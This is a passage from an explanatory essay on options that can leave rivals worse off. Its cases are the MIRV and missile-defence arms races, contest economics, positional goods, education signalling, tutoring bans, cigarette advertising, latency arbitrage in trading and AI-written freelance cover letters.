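*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses declassified American records to trace the decision to build MIRVs, missiles that each carry several warheads. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet missile defences. Several warheads could overwhelm a defence that might stop one, and they added firepower without new silos. Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the State Department opposed the programme because they expected it to push the Soviet Union to build MIRVs too.

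The first MIRV test took place in August 1968. The following June, Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, proposed that both superpowers "stop where we are" and ban MIRVs and missile defences. His agency calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads at the American silos. President Richard Nixon would not let him make the offer. *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970), a secret State Department memorandum, again advised that a MIRV ban and very low limits on missile defence would serve American security best.

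In April 1970, the United States proposed a ban on MIRVs on terms that the White House expected Moscow to refuse. The proposal required inspectors on Soviet territory and would have stopped testing and deployment but not production. The Soviets countered with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing. Each side wanted to keep the activity it most needed, since the Americans had nearly finished their tests and the Soviets had not begun. The analyst Michael Krepon writes in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that the Americans also demanded the dismantling of Soviet early-warning radars. He argues that the offer let the White House deflect pressure from Congress for a ban.

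The superpowers signed their first arms limitation agreement, SALT I, in May 1972. It capped missile launchers but not warheads. American officials saw this as a success. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of notes for explaining the agreement, points out that it interrupted Soviet programmes without affecting American MIRVs. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

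Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, helped block the ban on MIRVs. In March 1973, he privately told a colleague that equal numbers of MIRVs would just make it "a first strike world again". In December 1974, he told reporters he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Five years later, he told a Senate committee that if the two sides could have avoided MIRVs, "we would both be better off".

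### Was it a trap or a mistake?

Kissinger had wanted the weapon, and his last remark comes close to defining a harmful added option, but it is weak evidence of what he believed in 1969. In a true prisoner's dilemma, both players would welcome an enforceable ban. Nixon and Kissinger worked to prevent one because they expected to stay ahead. In the table's terms, they hoped for 60 against 4 and got 12 each. Kieninger concludes that they misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up, so the decision looks more like the result of a bad forecast than of a trap they saw but could not escape.

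Kissinger offered other explanations in his 1983 essay for Time, *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that MIRVs were the only funded strategic offensive programme that could counter the Soviet missile build-up, that the government had doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos, and that Moscow had ignored hints about a ban. Krepon finds this last claim disingenuous and asks why anyone would only hint about something so important. He also cites a July 1970 memo in which Kissinger warned Nixon that Soviet MIRVs would make American silos vulnerable. The Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* notes that the Senate had described the danger too, and in 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution to suspend the deployment of strategic weapons.

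Kissinger's first reason points to domestic pressures. The military wanted MIRVs, Congress had already paid for them, and the Vietnam War made new programmes hard to fund. If these pressures would have produced the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did, US-Soviet rivalry explains less of the outcome.

There is less evidence about the Soviet side, because these records are American. Kissinger warned Nixon in 1973 that unlimited MIRVs would greatly improve the Soviet position, which doesn't sound like a loss for both sides. American intelligence had seen the first signs of a Soviet programme in June 1969, so the Soviet Union might have built MIRVs even if the United States had stopped. Pavel Podvig argued in 2008, using Soviet documents, that Soviet missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to threaten most American silos. The Americans may therefore have lost less security than they feared.

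That fear still led President Jimmy Carter to approve a plan in 1979 to move 200 new missiles among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviet Union would not know which shelters to attack. His successor, Ronald Reagan, cancelled it.

Without MIRVs, the United States might have built hundreds more single-warhead missiles. By the calculation above, this would have been safer for both sides, but it would have cost more, and nobody knows whether either government would have stopped at a number the other could accept.

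MIRVs are therefore a plausible case of an extra option that did harm. The incentives and the increased danger to silos are well documented, but the claim that both states ended up less secure depends largely on a simple model and on what one of the people responsible later concluded.

### Removing a weapon from both sides

Giving up an option alone can help, as when an army burns the bridge behind it, but a state that gave up MIRVs alone would have gone from 12 surviving warheads to 4. Arms control is meant to remove the option from both sides at once, which requires each side to verify that the other has complied.

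MIRVs were easiest to ban before they worked. American officials believed they could detect flight tests from a distance, but they could not count the warheads on a finished missile without inspecting it. A test ban could therefore have stopped MIRVs only before either side had finished its tests, when the side that was ahead also had the most to gain by continuing.

By the summer of 1970, the Americans had completed their MIRV tests, so a ban on testing alone would have preserved their lead. In 1973, Kissinger proposed to stop the Soviet tests while the United States kept the MIRVs it had already deployed. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, rejected this, and Kissinger admitted in private that the American position was so cynical that it embarrassed him. In 1974, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed to limit each side to 1,320 MIRV-carrying launchers rather than ban MIRVs.

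The two countries eventually agreed to remove MIRVs from their land-based missiles under START II, which George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993. The treaty let both sides keep multiple warheads on submarines, where they create much less reason to strike first. The US Senate approved it in 1996, and Russia's parliament approved it in 2000 on conditions that tied it to the existing limits on missile defence. START II never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the treaty that contained those limits.

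The United States then did much of what START II would have required on its own. By 2014, it had reduced all its silo-based missiles to one warhead each, although it kept the ability to put more back. It gave up little because most of its deployed warheads were on submarines, so extra warheads in silos were no longer a dominant option, at least for the United States.

### Why a shield can lead to more warheads

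Missile defence can provoke a rival that relies on retaliation, even though an interceptor kills nobody in the rival's country. Suppose a state wants to be sure that 50 of its warheads would reach their targets, and its rival builds a defence that might stop 40. The state adds 40 warheads. If the defence works as well as the state feared, 50 still get through and both sides have spent money for nothing. If it stops only 10, 80 get through, and a war does more damage to the country that built the defence than if it had built none.

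A modest defence is also more useful to the side that strikes first. In the MIRV example, an interceptor force that could stop 12 warheads would do little against a full attack of 300. But the victim of a first strike would have only about 12 warheads left, and the same force might stop them all. Some arms controllers therefore opposed defences around cities but favoured defences around silos, because defending silos protects a state's ability to retaliate.

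The Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow in the 1960s, and American planners used it to justify missiles with several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). The United States planned its own missile defence, which survived in the Senate by one vote in 1969. In 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. The two countries later cut the limit to one site each.

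The treaty lasted three decades, and its supporters think it succeeded in removing a harmful option. But the United States may have given up little. According to the 1972 briefing notes, Congress would not have paid for the full American system. States find it easier to ban weapons they were unlikely to build anyway, so the treaty's survival doesn't show how well such agreements work for weapons governments badly want.

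The treaty also tested whether missile defence was driving the growth in warheads. Krepon wrote on Arms Control Wonk in 2016 that the arms race "didn't skip a beat" after the treaty restricted defences. Moscow's missile defences had been a main reason for American MIRVs, yet the United States kept deploying MIRVs even after it knew those defences would stay small. Defences may have helped to start the arms race, but by then the race had other causes.

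### After the ABM Treaty

In 2001, the George W. Bush administration wanted to escape the ABM Treaty's limits. It considered national missile defence essential to protecting American territory, as Burr (2001) notes in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. In December it announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

*The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) argues that the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 gave Russia and China a powerful incentive to develop weapons that could evade or penetrate American defences. In 2018, President Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian weapons as a direct response to the withdrawal. His statement is evidence for the argument, but a leader has reason to blame a rival for weapons he might have wanted anyway. American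 and Russian deployed arsenals shrank for more than a decade after 2002, so the withdrawal may have changed the kinds of weapons Russia built more than their number.

In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a much larger system, now called the Golden Dome. It would use interceptors on land, at sea and in space against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. The program's leaders have since set narrower first goals, which the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes as stopping a strike on U.S. leaders or an attack by a smaller nuclear power.

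There is a reasonable case for this narrower aim. War on the Rocks estimates that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 long-range missiles at once, and that a single missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads. Stopping even a few of them could save millions of lives. A limited defence might also deter a small attack by making it less likely to succeed. But it may not work. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defences over seven decades, and according to the same article, none has been shown to stop a single warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

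Lamb and Grego think the programme is dangerous even if it fails, because rivals plan for what it might become. They expect rivals to build more warheads, new delivery systems and anti-satellite weapons. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) likewise warns that the programme could lead to an arms race without providing the promised protection. Russia could respond quickly by adding warheads to its existing missiles. No treaty now prevents this, because New START, which had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026.

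It is too early to tell whether Golden Dome has had these effects. China is enlarging its arsenal, but the expansion was well under way before Trump's order. Fear of earlier American defences and a wish for the status of a leading nuclear power may both have contributed. Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test, Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space* (2026) cites a Reuters report that China recently tested an anti-satellite weapon. Such a weapon could attack interceptors in orbit, but China also has reason to threaten the spy and communications satellites that American forces already use.

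Much of Golden Dome may never be built. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă* reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects the space-based interceptors alone to cost more than $700 billion, while the whole programme's announced budget is $185 billion. The general in charge has said he will not pursue the interceptors if they cost too much. If rivals have enlarged their arsenals by the time the United States decides, cancelling the programme would not remove the extra warheads.

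When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, according to *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that they also promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but set no deadline or format for the talks and did not commit to a new treaty.

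## Credentials, status goods and advertising

Some rewards depend on rank. If every applicant to a leading university works harder, the university still admits the same number of students. A new way to compete can therefore lead all the applicants to spend more time and money without creating any more places. Job applications written by AI and races to trade faster raise the same problem.

Economists model such competition as a contest. Suppose n equal rivals want a prize worth 100. If they can't spend anything to win it, they draw lots and each expects 100/n. Now let them spend, and let each one's chance of winning equal their share of the total. A rival who spends x while the others spend Y in total expects

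100x/(x + Y) − x.

One more unit of spending raises the first term by 100Y/(x + Y)², so it pays to spend more until this equals 1. When all rivals spend the same amount, each spends 100(n − 1)/n² and expects

100/n − 100(n − 1)/n² = 100/n².

| Rivals | Each expects without spending | Each spends | Each expects with spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

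In equilibrium, ten rivals together spend 90 to win a prize of 100. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites laboratory experiments in which people often spend even more than that. A rival who stops alone wins nothing, because only those who spend can win. An agreement to spend nothing therefore helps its members only if all ten join. In the Braess network, by contrast, an agreement among just over 1,000 of the 4,000 drivers was enough to help its members.

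Raising the cost of competing doesn't help the rivals either. Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives formulas in which the payoff doesn't depend on the price of effort. If the price doubles, rivals buy half as much effort and pay the same in total. They gain only if the extra cost is a tax and they get the revenue back. Useful by-products have a similar effect. If half of what rivals spend comes back to them as valuable skill, they spend twice as much and end up as well off as before, so only outsiders gain.

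When rivals value a prize differently, a contest may not leave them all worse off than a coin toss would. Suppose one values the prize at 300 and the other at 100. The first expects 150 from a coin toss and about 169 from the contest, while the second expects 50 from a coin toss and about 6 from the contest. The contest wastes money, but it gives the prize more often to the person who values it more.

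### Helmets, houses and holidays

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) used ice hockey to show why people might want a rule against something they all do. Players kept skating bareheaded even after a stick injured Teddy Green's brain. One told Newsweek that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". Yet players almost always voted for compulsory helmets in secret ballots, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005).

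Many hockey players thought that helmets made them less effective. If they were right, a player gains an edge by going without one, but the edge disappears when everyone does the same, and the injuries remain. But Newsweek also mentioned vanity and fear of ridicule. A player who fears only ridicule will gladly wear a helmet once the others do, so his problem is more like the coordination game Hi-lo than a contest. Most players were already wearing helmets by 1979, when the National Hockey League made them compulsory for newcomers. That would be odd if going without were a dominant option.

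The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His definition, quoted in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, covers things whose scarcity is absolute or socially imposed and things that crowding spoils. He argued that economic growth can't satisfy people's wish for leadership posts or exclusive access, however much else it provides. Nye, in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, views competition for positional goods more favorably because he thinks it helps spread the benefits of growth.

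Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, explains how the competition distorts what people buy. He reports that most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But they would choose four weeks of holiday where others have six over two weeks where others have one. Rank matters more to them for houses than for holidays, so each person has a reason to work longer and buy a bigger house. When everyone does this, the ranking of houses stays the same and everyone has less time off. If rank mattered equally for both, this competition would not arise, because whatever a person gained in one ranking they would lose in the other.

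*Should regulators care that we buy so many things* (2024) calls workplace safety a more serious example. By Frank's reasoning, a parent might accept a more dangerous job for higher pay to outbid others for a house near a good school. If all parents do this, the same families get the same houses, but more parents get hurt.

Frank proposes taxing this spending. *Assume the Positional* replies that he overstates the case for government action because other mechanisms already reduce the waste. Limiting status spending may not help everyone. In the model in *Cardinal Sins*, the policy that maximises total welfare can leave the rich worse off than free competition does.

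### A degree as a signal

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that education can be worthwhile for a student even if it teaches nothing useful. Suppose that 80% of workers are able and will produce 20 over their careers, and the rest will produce 10. Employers can't tell them apart, so they pay everyone the average, 18. Colleges then open, and each year of study costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 2, counting effort as well as fees.

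An able worker can now take an 18-month course, earn 20 and keep 18.5. A less able worker would keep only 17, so at first employers can use the course to identify able workers. As more of them take it, employers cut the pay of those without it towards 10. Once that pay falls below 17, less able workers take the course too. Employers can then no longer use it to tell the two groups apart, so able workers need a longer one. The course stops getting longer at five years, when a less able worker who studies keeps 20 − 10 = 10 and gains nothing by it. Able workers take the five-year course and keep 15, because they would get only 10 without it. Less able workers get 10, and both groups used to get 18.

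Signalling harms everyone in this example only because able workers are the majority. If only 20% of workers were able, the original wage would be 12, and the courses would leave able workers 3 better off and the others 2 worse off. The model also has other equilibria, including one in which employers ignore courses and nobody studies. In the model, knowing who is able doesn't raise output, but real employers could use that knowledge to put people in jobs that suit them.

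*Defensive Education* quotes the economist Lester Thurow, who wrote in 1972 that schooling may become "a defensive necessity" if employers rank applicants by it. People then study to avoid falling behind others who study.

### How much of the return is skill

Estimates of the signalling share vary widely. *Education as an investment and a screening device*, an early study, tentatively put it at up to half of net earnings differences, using a sample much brighter than the general population. Bryan Caplan argued in 2018 for about 80%. Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2022) estimated 30% in Norway, where different places lengthened compulsory schooling at different times. They found that the return to an extra year was 7.2% for the individual and 5% for society.

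Studies disagree on whether certificates themselves raise earnings. Clark and Martorell (2014) compared Texas students who barely passed the exam for a high-school diploma with those who barely failed, and found little difference in later earnings. Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000) compared dropouts with the same scores on an equivalency test in states with different pass marks. They found that passing raised the earnings of young white dropouts by 10% to 19%, but found no clear effect for minority dropouts. Both studies measure the value of a certificate to people near the pass mark, which is a small part of what years of schooling might signal.

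The Norwegian estimate is the most convincing of these, because the change in the law gave some people more schooling for reasons unrelated to their ability. But it concerns basic schooling, and signalling may account for more of the return to a second degree. If 70% of the return comes from skill, most of what students gain doesn't come at other people's expense, so the estimate also gives little support to the idea that schooling as a whole is a harmful option.

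### Limits on private tutoring

South Korea has tried several times to limit competition between pupils. From 1969 it replaced middle school entrance exams with a lottery, and the competition moved to later stages of schooling. In 1980 the military government banned most private tutoring. Some wealthy families hired tutors in secret and paid extra for the risk. Later governments relaxed the ban, and the Constitutional Court struck down the rest in 2000.

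South Korean cities set closing times for cram schools, such as 10 p.m. in Seoul. Choi and Choi (2016) found that these curfews did not significantly reduce the time or money families spent on tutoring, and that high-school students switched to other forms of tutoring. In 2024, families spent about 29 trillion won on private education, and 80% of pupils took part.

China went further in July 2021, when it barred companies from teaching school subjects for profit and banned such classes at weekends and in holidays. The education ministry reported the following year that more than nine in ten tutoring centres had closed. But journalists found tutors still teaching in private homes at higher prices, some posing as housekeepers.

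China kept the university entrance exam, so each family still gained from any preparation that others lacked. The contest model predicts that, if families are equal, higher prices for secret lessons would reduce tutoring without making families better off. But families are unequal, and a ban that only the rich can evade also changes who wins. Some families who obeyed the ban may have saved money and sleep, but there are no good records of secret lessons to weigh against those savings.

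Making rank depend less on spending works better in the model. If each rival's chance of winning depends on the square root of spending, two rivals spend 12.5 each instead of 25, and each has an expected net gain of 37.5. A university could do something similar by drawing lots among all applicants above a certain mark, although families would then compete to reach that mark.

### Neighbours' incomes and spending

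Erzo Luttmer found in American data that a rise in neighbours' earnings lowers a person's reported happiness by about as much as an equal fall in their own income. Taken literally, this means that giving everyone in a neighbourhood the same raise would make them no happier. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016), however, links richer people nearby to greater well-being, and richer people in the wider region to less. Richer neighbours can pay for better public services, while a richer region can raise the cost of living, so envy may not be the main cause of these patterns.

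Experiments avoid some of these problems. Card and colleagues (2012) told a random group of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' pay. Those who earned less than their unit's median became less satisfied, and those who earned more became no happier.

Frank cites a study by Neumark and Postlewaite in which a woman was 16% to 25% more likely to seek paid work if her sister's husband earned more than her own. He also argues that spending by the rich leads people just below them to spend more, and so on down the income scale. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, which he says is more than twice the increase traditional theories predict. But mortgage rates were very high in 1980, and more households later had two earners, which could also explain some of the growth. British spending on toys fits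 his account poorly. Between 1968 and 1995, the richest fifth of families more than doubled their spending on toys, while the poorest fifth hardly changed what they spent, perhaps because they couldn't afford more.

Lotteries give better evidence, because chance decides who gets richer. A Dutch lottery awards cash and a BMW to ticket holders in a randomly drawn postcode. Kuhn and colleagues (2011) found that non-players living next door to winners owned more cars than other non-players. In Canada, Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick (2020) found that larger lottery prizes led to more borrowing and more bankruptcies among the winners' neighbours. The evidence that people copy their neighbours' spending is fairly strong. It is less clear that a whole neighbourhood ends up worse off, since a bigger car has uses besides impressing people.

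### The cigarette advertising ban

American television and radio stopped carrying cigarette advertisements on 2 January 1971, under a law that President Nixon had signed the previous April, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. In 1969 the cigarette companies had offered to withdraw the advertisements if Congress protected their agreement from antitrust law. Like the hockey players, they seemed to want a rule that would bind all of them.

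The contest model fits if advertising mainly moves smokers between brands. Gallet (1999), in *The effect of the 1971 advertising ban on behavior*, supports this with the finding that advertising had no significant effect on demand before or after the ban. If so, the companies could all have saved money by cutting advertising together.

*The impact of advertising regulation on industry* reports that companies' spending fell sharply at first, but within five years was higher than before the ban. Companies had moved their advertising into print, and later put more money into promotions such as discounts and free gifts, much as fishers buy bigger engines when a government bans new gear. In the study's model, 26% of the rise in spending came from learning and the rest from how competition in the industry developed over time.

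Profits may nevertheless have risen after the ban. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) concluded from share prices that the ban made the companies more valuable, and Eckard (1991) found higher profit margins and more stable market shares afterwards. But the companies may have gained less from cutting wasteful advertising than from the disappearance of most anti-smoking messages. Until 1971, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements also had to carry these messages. An article published by the Cato Institute reports that cigarette consumption per person fell by 1.6% a year from 1964 to 1970, and by 2.6% a year in the last three of those years, when the messages ran. Sales rose after the ban.

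The cigarette companies may also have gained from weaker competition. Gallet found that advertising had stimulated competition before the ban. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers stuck more to their existing brands after the ban, which makes it harder to launch a new one. But it also found that they became more sensitive to price, which would have limited how much the companies could charge. It is well documented that the companies saved money in the first few years, but not that ending the advertising race brought them a lasting gain.

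Cigarette advertising also paid for television programmes, and some of it drew attention to the harm smoking did. In the 1930s and 1940s, brands competed by claiming to cause less coughing and throat irritation. The magazine Regulation (1986) points out that these claims constantly reminded people of what smoking did to them. But the National Cancer Institute (2020) notes that heavy cigarette advertising in a newspaper or other outlet tends to suppress its coverage of smoking and health. When the companies moved their advertising money from television into print, they gave magazines a new reason to avoid covering those risks.

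## Software agents in markets: trading speed and automated applications

Software already competes on behalf of many separate owners in financial markets, where trading programs race each other to the exchange, and on job sites, where language models write applications. Both kinds of market record failed attempts as well as successful ones. These records suggest that a new tool can benefit each user while making the market work worse. But some people gained in each case, so neither is a strict example of an added option that leaves everyone worse off.

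### How a trader picks off a stale price

Most exchanges keep a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Firms called market makers post many of these offers and earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. The exchange handles messages about a given share one at a time, in the order they arrive.

Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at £9.99 and sell it at £10.01. The price of a related asset then jumps, and every firm watching can see that the share is now worth £10.05. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer to sell, while other firms' programs send orders to buy at £10.01. If a buyer's order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer gains 4 pence a share at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

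The firm whose message reaches the exchange first takes the whole gain, even if its lead is only a few millionths of a second and every firm has the same information. If ten firms react equally fast, the exchange still has to put one message ahead of the rest.

Prices often go stale. A change in American stock-index futures in Chicago can affect the value of funds and shares around the world. The same American share also trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, and its price on one can lag behind the others.

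### Why every firm buys speed

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the exchanges' rules for the race to trade faster. In their model, market makers expect to lose races, so they charge investors wider spreads to cover the losses.

Suppose ten equally fast firms watch a share, one of them (the market maker) posts the offers, and £100 is at stake in each race. The market maker loses nine races in ten, which costs it an average of £90 a race, while each of the other nine firms gains an average of £10. Posting offers is worthwhile only if it also earns £10 a race, so the spread must bring in £100 a race from investors, the full amount the firms are racing for. If speed costs each firm £10 a race, the ten firms together spend the whole £100 on cables, antennas and programmers.

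A faster connection can also leave the racing firms worse off. Suppose two firms snipe offers from slower traders, the gains total £100 a day, and a faster link costs £20 a day. Each firm's daily profit is:

| | Rival has the old link | Rival has the fast link |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm has the fast link** | £80 | £30 |
| **This firm has the old link** | £50 | £0 |

Both firms buy the link, and each one's profit falls from £50 to £30. The slower traders lose £100 a day either way.

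Spending on trading speed can be large. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a privately built cable between Chicago and the New York area, a $300 million project from 2010. The cable cut a message's round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links soon overtook it.

Trading firms became faster without using up the opportunities to profit from price gaps. Budish and colleagues studied the gaps between a stock-index future and a fund that tracks the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the research, describes these profits as looking like a "constant".

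### What the exchange's records show

Ordinary market data leave out orders that fail, so a researcher can see who won a race but not who lost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, solved this problem with all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants went after the same offer at almost the same time and at least one failed. For shares in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, they found:

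| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share | 537 a day, about one a minute |
| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |

In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's, because small random delays inside the exchange's computers changed the order. The winner's trade showed a loss one second later in about a fifth of races.

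Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost other traders about 0.005% of what they trade, or around 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. They calculate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They estimate the total at stake to be about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion) in the world's stock markets.

The counts of races are strong evidence because they come from direct records of winners and losers. The worldwide figure is much less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to every stock market. It also measures what firms win in races and doesn't directly measure how much they spend on speed. The 17% saving is a calculation that assumes market makers would pass on what they no longer lose to snipers.

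Six firms won 82% of the races. They took about 80% of the shares traded in races but had posted only 42% of the offers, so money flows from slower traders to a small group of fast ones. Aquilina and colleagues point out that this group has good reason to keep the present rules.

So not everyone's payoff fell. The six firms might have earned more if none of them had bought the latest upgrade, as in the example with two firms, but the exchange's messages don't include the firms' costs, which are needed to check this.

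### The case for fast trading

According to Romero, defenders of fast trading say it makes markets more efficient and more liquid, meaning people can trade more easily and cheaply. A market maker who can cancel offers quickly faces less risk from each one and can quote a narrower spread.

There is good evidence that automated trading and faster connections can improve liquidity. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's automation of its price quotes in 2003 and found that more trading by computer narrowed spreads for large companies' shares. Brogaard and colleagues (2015) found that the buyers of an optional faster connection to the Stockholm exchange were mainly market makers, and that liquidity improved.

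But automation may help even if making trades a few microseconds faster does not. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading made markets cheaper to use, and note that most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds.

In the later race, heavy rain temporarily removed the fastest traders' advantage by disrupting the microwave links between Chicago and New York. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) found that trading costs fell during these disruptions. Speed therefore seems to help investors when market makers use it to protect their offers, but to hurt them when a few firms use it to snipe.

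### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price. If one firm is 5 microseconds faster than its rivals, there are only 5 microseconds in each period when news would arrive early enough for that firm to react but too late for the others. With a period of a tenth of a second, that would happen about one time in 20,000.

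When several firms see the news in time, they have to compete on price. In the example of the stale £10.01 offer, they would bid against each other until the price was close to £10.05, so the market maker would lose almost nothing. Firms could still buy faster links, but a slightly faster link would earn them very little. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues also argued that batches would make markets deeper and less prone to sudden small crashes.

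Exchanges have tried related ideas, but no trial cleanly tests this one. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. The pandemic was disrupting markets that month, so it is hard to compare results before and after the switch. In Europe, Cboe runs very short auctions alongside its continuous market, so firms can keep racing in the continuous market.

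Other exchanges have added delays, known as speed bumps. The American exchange IEX holds up incoming orders for 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update the prices of some standing orders. NYSE American copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later. In Canada, the exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders in 2015 but exempted an order type that market makers could use. Chen and colleagues (2017) found that market makers on Alpha did better but trading costs rose across the Canadian market, so a delay on one exchange can shift harm to others.

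Exchanges also have a financial reason to keep the race going, because they sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own.

### When anyone can write a tailored letter

On Freelancer.com, people bid for small jobs and send a short letter with each bid. According to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. A letter tailored to the job used to show that the writer had put effort into it. Like a degree in Spence's model, it could identify able workers because writing one took them less effort than it took others.

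Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on one site between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the site added its own tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. They used a language model to score letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they addressed the particular job. The average score was 5.2 before ChatGPT, and 11.9 for letters written with the site's tool.

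Before ChatGPT, improving a letter by one standard deviation raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. By mid-2024, the equivalent cut had fallen to about $15. Better letters had also predicted that the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating, but they no longer did. The time a freelancer spent on an application still predicted good work, but employers can't see that time, and the highest-scoring letters written with the tool tended to take the least time.

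The average job received 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers filled about the same share of jobs, so an application's chance of success fell by more than half. AI may not explain all of this, since the number of freelancers applying also grew.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined the site's tool more directly, using 5.8 million bids from 2023. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers compared these members with everyone else before and after its launch. Access to the tool made letters more tailored, especially for people who had previously written generic ones. It also seemed to raise the chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, but this result did not hold up well in the researchers' checks.

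Across the site, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, with a drop of 70% for letters written with the tool and 36% for those written without it. People who wrote their own letters therefore lost part of the benefit of tailoring them because other people had the tool. Employers who had hired before discounted tailored letters more than newcomers did, probably because they knew what applications used to look like.

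### Who lost when letters became less useful

To estimate who would get hired if letters carried no information, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the site before ChatGPT and removed the letters from it. Employers in the model then hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The changes also depend on what a job costs the freelancer to do, which limits how low that person can bid:

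| Change in chance of being hired | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| **Most able fifth** | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| **Least able fifth** | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Without letters, employers rely more on price, which hurts able freelancers because they tend to need higher pay. Average wages fall by 5%. Freelancers as a group are 4% worse off, even counting the time they save by not writing letters. Employers gain slightly because lower wages more than make up for weaker hires. Not all freelancers lose, since the loss falls mainly on the strongest applicants and many weaker ones gain.

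These changes in hiring are simulated and may overstate what has happened so far. Employers in 2024 still gave letters some weight, and the model leaves out any help that AI gives freelancers with the work itself. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the first months after the tool's launch, but they found that the link between a freelancer's reputation on the site and employers' replies grew 22% stronger. This could make it harder for newcomers to get a first job, however good they are.

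Help with writing can also make applicants easier to judge. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, some of whom got software that improved their writing but did not generate text. Employers hired jobseekers with the software 8% more often, at 10% higher wages, and were no less satisfied with them. The software reduced errors and made résumés easier to read, but it didn't make every applicant seem to have studied the job. The experiment can't show what would happen if everyone had the software, because some of the extra hires may have come at the expense of applicants without it.

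*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people, which helps strong writers only if recruiters can tell which letters those are.

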